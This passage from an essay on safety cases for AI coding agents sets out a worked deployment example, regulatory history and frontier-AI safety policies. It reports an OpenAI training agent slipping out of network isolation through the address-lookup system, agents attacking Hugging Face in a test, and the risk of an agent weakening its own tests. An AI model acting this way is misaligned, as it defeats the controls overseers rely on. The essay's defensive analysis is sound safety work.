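The last doubt changed the content of the case, which had omitted a known hazard. The people writing the case keep a record of the doubts they have answered, so that later readers can see what they considered and disagree with it. Independent reviewers then examine the whole case. The method is sensible, but Hawkins illustrates it with one simple example and doesn't test whether it reduces bias. People who want a product approved may also write down only the doubts they can answer.

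Another remedy is to have someone else write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence, among others, has reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Neither objection seems decisive for a small team. The shop can easily give an outsider two days and a disposable copy of its systems, and ask for the best argument against approval.

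Putting a number on the reader's confidence in a safety argument is less promising. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any proposed technique gives trustworthy results when practising engineers use it. According to its abstract, inventors usually support their techniques with an example that gives a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment. Testing can support a bound on a failure rate, but a claim like "we are 95% confident in this safety case" may have no such basis.

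### A draft case for an agent that deploys code

Suppose the shop wants its agent to release new versions of its website to customers. This requires new write access, so the shop needs a new hazard analysis, and it writes the safety case at the same time. The agent submits each version to a deployment service and never holds a credential for the live servers. The service runs the shop's tests, then shows the new version to 5% of visitors for half an hour before releasing it to everyone. If sales stop at any point, the service restores the old version.

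The main claim is that the agent can release ten versions a week through this service without permanently losing an order, and with at most one sales interruption a year longer than 15 minutes. The claim covers one version of the agent and excludes changes to the database's structure, which still go through the migration service.

The figures below are invented, but the shop would need evidence of each kind.

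| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent can't permanently destroy orders | The database refused every deletion sent from the agent's account, and a separately held copy restored every order | There may be another route to the orders | Barrier |
| 2. Only versions that pass the tests go live | The service refused 50 versions altered after testing | The agent could weaken the tests | Barrier |
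| 3. The service restores sales within 15 minutes | It did so for all 60 versions that developers broke on purpose | Some faults don't stop sales | Barrier |
| 4. Staff notice hidden faults within a day | They found 9 of 10 planted pricing errors | Nobody may check at weekends | People |
| 5. The agent breaks sales in fewer than 1% of releases | 300 clean runs across 20 hazards | The tests may have missed a hazard | Agent's behaviour |

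A reviewer can find a serious gap in claim 1. The agent's account can't delete orders, but the website's account might be able to, and the agent writes the code that runs under that account. The agent could therefore destroy orders by releasing a faulty version, without using a forbidden credential. The shop has to remove the website's permission to delete orders and repeat the deletion tests from that account. The website still has to update orders, so it could overwrite them with wrong values. To protect against this, the shop keeps the separate copy where neither account can change it, and has the database add every new order to that copy immediately.

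Because of the doubt about claim 2, the shop also has to keep the tests a release must pass in a place the agent can't edit, since a coding agent normally edits tests as part of its work.

Claims 2 and 3 both depend on the deployment service, so one fault in it could release an untested version and also prevent the shop from restoring the old one. The shop can reduce this risk by giving a developer a separate way to restore the old version through the cloud host, and by practising it every month.

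The reviewer can use the last column to check whether the main claim would hold if the agent behaved much worse than expected. The shop makes about 520 releases a year, so an agent that breaks sales in 1% of them would do so about five times a year. The service passed sixty tests without a failure, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%. At that rate, the shop would have a long interruption about once every four years. If the agent instead broke sales in 20% of releases, the same service could let through about five long interruptions a year, and that part of the main claim would fail.

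The claim about permanently losing orders would still hold because it depends on the database and the separate copy. Protection against an irreversible loss should depend on safeguards like these.

Some risk remains even if every claim is true. A wrong price could stay on the website for a day, and staff missed one planted error in ten. British safety law often requires companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing them further would cost grossly more than it is worth. Someone has to make that judgement and sign it. For the shop, this should be the manager who would have to answer to overcharged customers, not the developer who wants faster releases.

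### Why "similar to the last version" isn't enough

The Therac-25 reached the US market without a safety argument of this kind. According to Leveson and Turner, the FDA required only a premarket notification that the machine was substantially equivalent to a product already on sale, not the more demanding premarket approval.

A new device can closely resemble an old one and still be much more dangerous. A reviewer who noted that the Therac-25's software resembled the Therac-20's could have been reassured by the older machine's safety record, but that record depended on circuits that AECL had left out of the Therac-25.

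In 2011, a US Institute of Medicine committee concluded that the equivalence route generally doesn't evaluate whether a device is safe and effective, and recommended replacing it. Defenders of the route reply that makers shouldn't have to repeat years of clinical research for a small improvement to a familiar product. That is reasonable if someone examines the differences closely. The FDA's pump guidance partly meets this condition by asking for a safety case even when the maker claims equivalence.

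Comparisons with the previous version can also hide a gradual decline in safety. Suppose a team accepts any new model that causes at most 10% more harmful actions than the last one. After ten updates, the rate could be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the original, even though every update passed. The shop avoids this by comparing each version with the same fixed limits.

"Similar" is also hard to define for a language model. Two models can have the same name, price and benchmark score but react differently to a failed credential. Scores on ordinary tasks are weak evidence about rare hazards. The evidence for claim 5 is therefore no longer valid when the model changes, but the evidence for claims 1 to 3 mostly remains valid if the shop tested those barriers with deliberate attacks and not just with the old agent.

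Some clinical software in the US doesn't need an equivalence comparison. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from device regulation, including software for hospital administration and, under certain conditions, electronic patient records. It also excludes software that gives recommendations to health professionals, provided the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA said it didn't intend to enforce device rules for some software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

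The exclusion for recommendations makes sense only if the professional can check them. Teams that treat a coding agent as an adviser because a person approves its commands likewise assume that the person can check those commands. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so a team should have to show that its reviewers can catch mistakes before it counts their approval as a safeguard.

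### Safety cases at AI companies

AI developers have begun to apply safety cases to whole models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety policies.

Feakins and colleagues think much of this work borrows the name of safety engineering without following its practice. They say researchers mostly ask whether they can find a problem in a finished model, while safety engineers start building the argument with the first design decision. They give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of many engineering decisions made during development, not just because test flights didn't end in a crash. The criticism is fair, but the engineers' approach may be harder to apply to a language model than to an engine,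 because developers often can't predict what a training decision will do.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any training by trial and reward on its most advanced models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

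In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company handles a model from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, explains that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The review covers the safeguards as well as the model. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust a model's good behaviour alone to prevent harm.

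An incident on 20 September shows why such an argument should rest on more than one barrier. OpenAI's training environment was supposed to have no internet access, but an agent working on a search task found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers and a faster way to halt research jobs.

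OpenAI still does most of the checking itself. An internal advisory group may examine decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. Outside testers also examine its most capable models before release. They can report what they find, but they can't refuse permission for a release as a regulator could.

### Proposals to regulate AI like medical products

Some researchers have wanted a regulator with that power for years. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed FDA-style oversight of the most general AI models, with approval at several stages and the burden of proof on developers. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report by the AI Now Institute in New York based on a discussion among experts, stressed that much of the FDA's influence comes from its control over what reaches the market.

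The US has no equivalent of the FDA for AI, but leading developers now support some mandatory checks. OpenAI wants Congress to pass national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities. It has also backed California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing for the most advanced developers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, often by making compliance too expensive for its rivals.

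Sacks's charge deserves an answer even if Amodei's concern is sincere. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for an assessment that would ruin a small competitor. But the same objection applies to almost any safety rule that large companies support, so it isn't enough to decide whether this rule is a good one. The details matter more, such as whether small developers are exempt, who chooses the assessors, and whether the companies under review write the tests.

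FDA-style approval would also have major drawbacks for coding agents. Habli and colleagues note that money spent on a safety case will probably come out of other safety work. A small company might do better to spend a week practising restores than writing a long document. Delay can also be dangerous if customers have to keep using a worse model during the review. If each review took three months and a vendor released a new model every two months, the approved model would always be out of date.

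General-purpose use is harder to approve because a vendor can't list every system that an agent may interact with. An approval that covered every use would either rely on vague requirements or forbid many harmless tasks.

### Approving the deployment instead of the model

These objections are much weaker if the approval covers a particular deployment. The shop's case concerns one agent, one website and one deployment service. When a new model arrives, the shop doesn't have to start again. It repeats the tests of the agent's behaviour and confirms that nothing around the barriers has changed. Its change plan already sets out which updates need a full review.

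The effort can also match the possible harm. An agent that edits a test website needs no formal safety case. One that releases code for an online shop might need a few pages of safety argument and a reviewer from another team. An agent that can change a hospital's drug orders should need an outside assessor who can refuse to approve it.

Vendors can reduce the work by publishing evidence that many customers need, such as which permissions the agent program enforces and how it behaves when a credential fails. Each customer would still have to show that the evidence applies to its own setup, or it would be relying on another argument from similarity.

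Approving individual deployments can't replace every check on the model itself. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before OpenAI had sold that model to anyone, so no customer's safety case could have prevented the attack. A model that can help an attacker break into many companies is also dangerous wherever it runs. Developers therefore need their own safety cases for training and internal use, while customers make the case for giving an agent access to a particular system.

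A regulator also couldn't read every safety case, because there would be too many deployments. It could require cases only for critical systems, accredit independent assessors and inspect a random sample of their work. The assessors would need protection from pressure to please the companies that pay them. The regulator could assign the assessor and collect the fee, so that a company can't shop around for an easy approval.

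The assessor has to be free to conclude that no agent should do the job. Doshi and colleagues think some high-stakes settings may call for very limited autonomy, or no agent at all. The assessor should refuse to approve the agent if a hospital's only argument that staff would notice a lost drug order is that the agent would report it.
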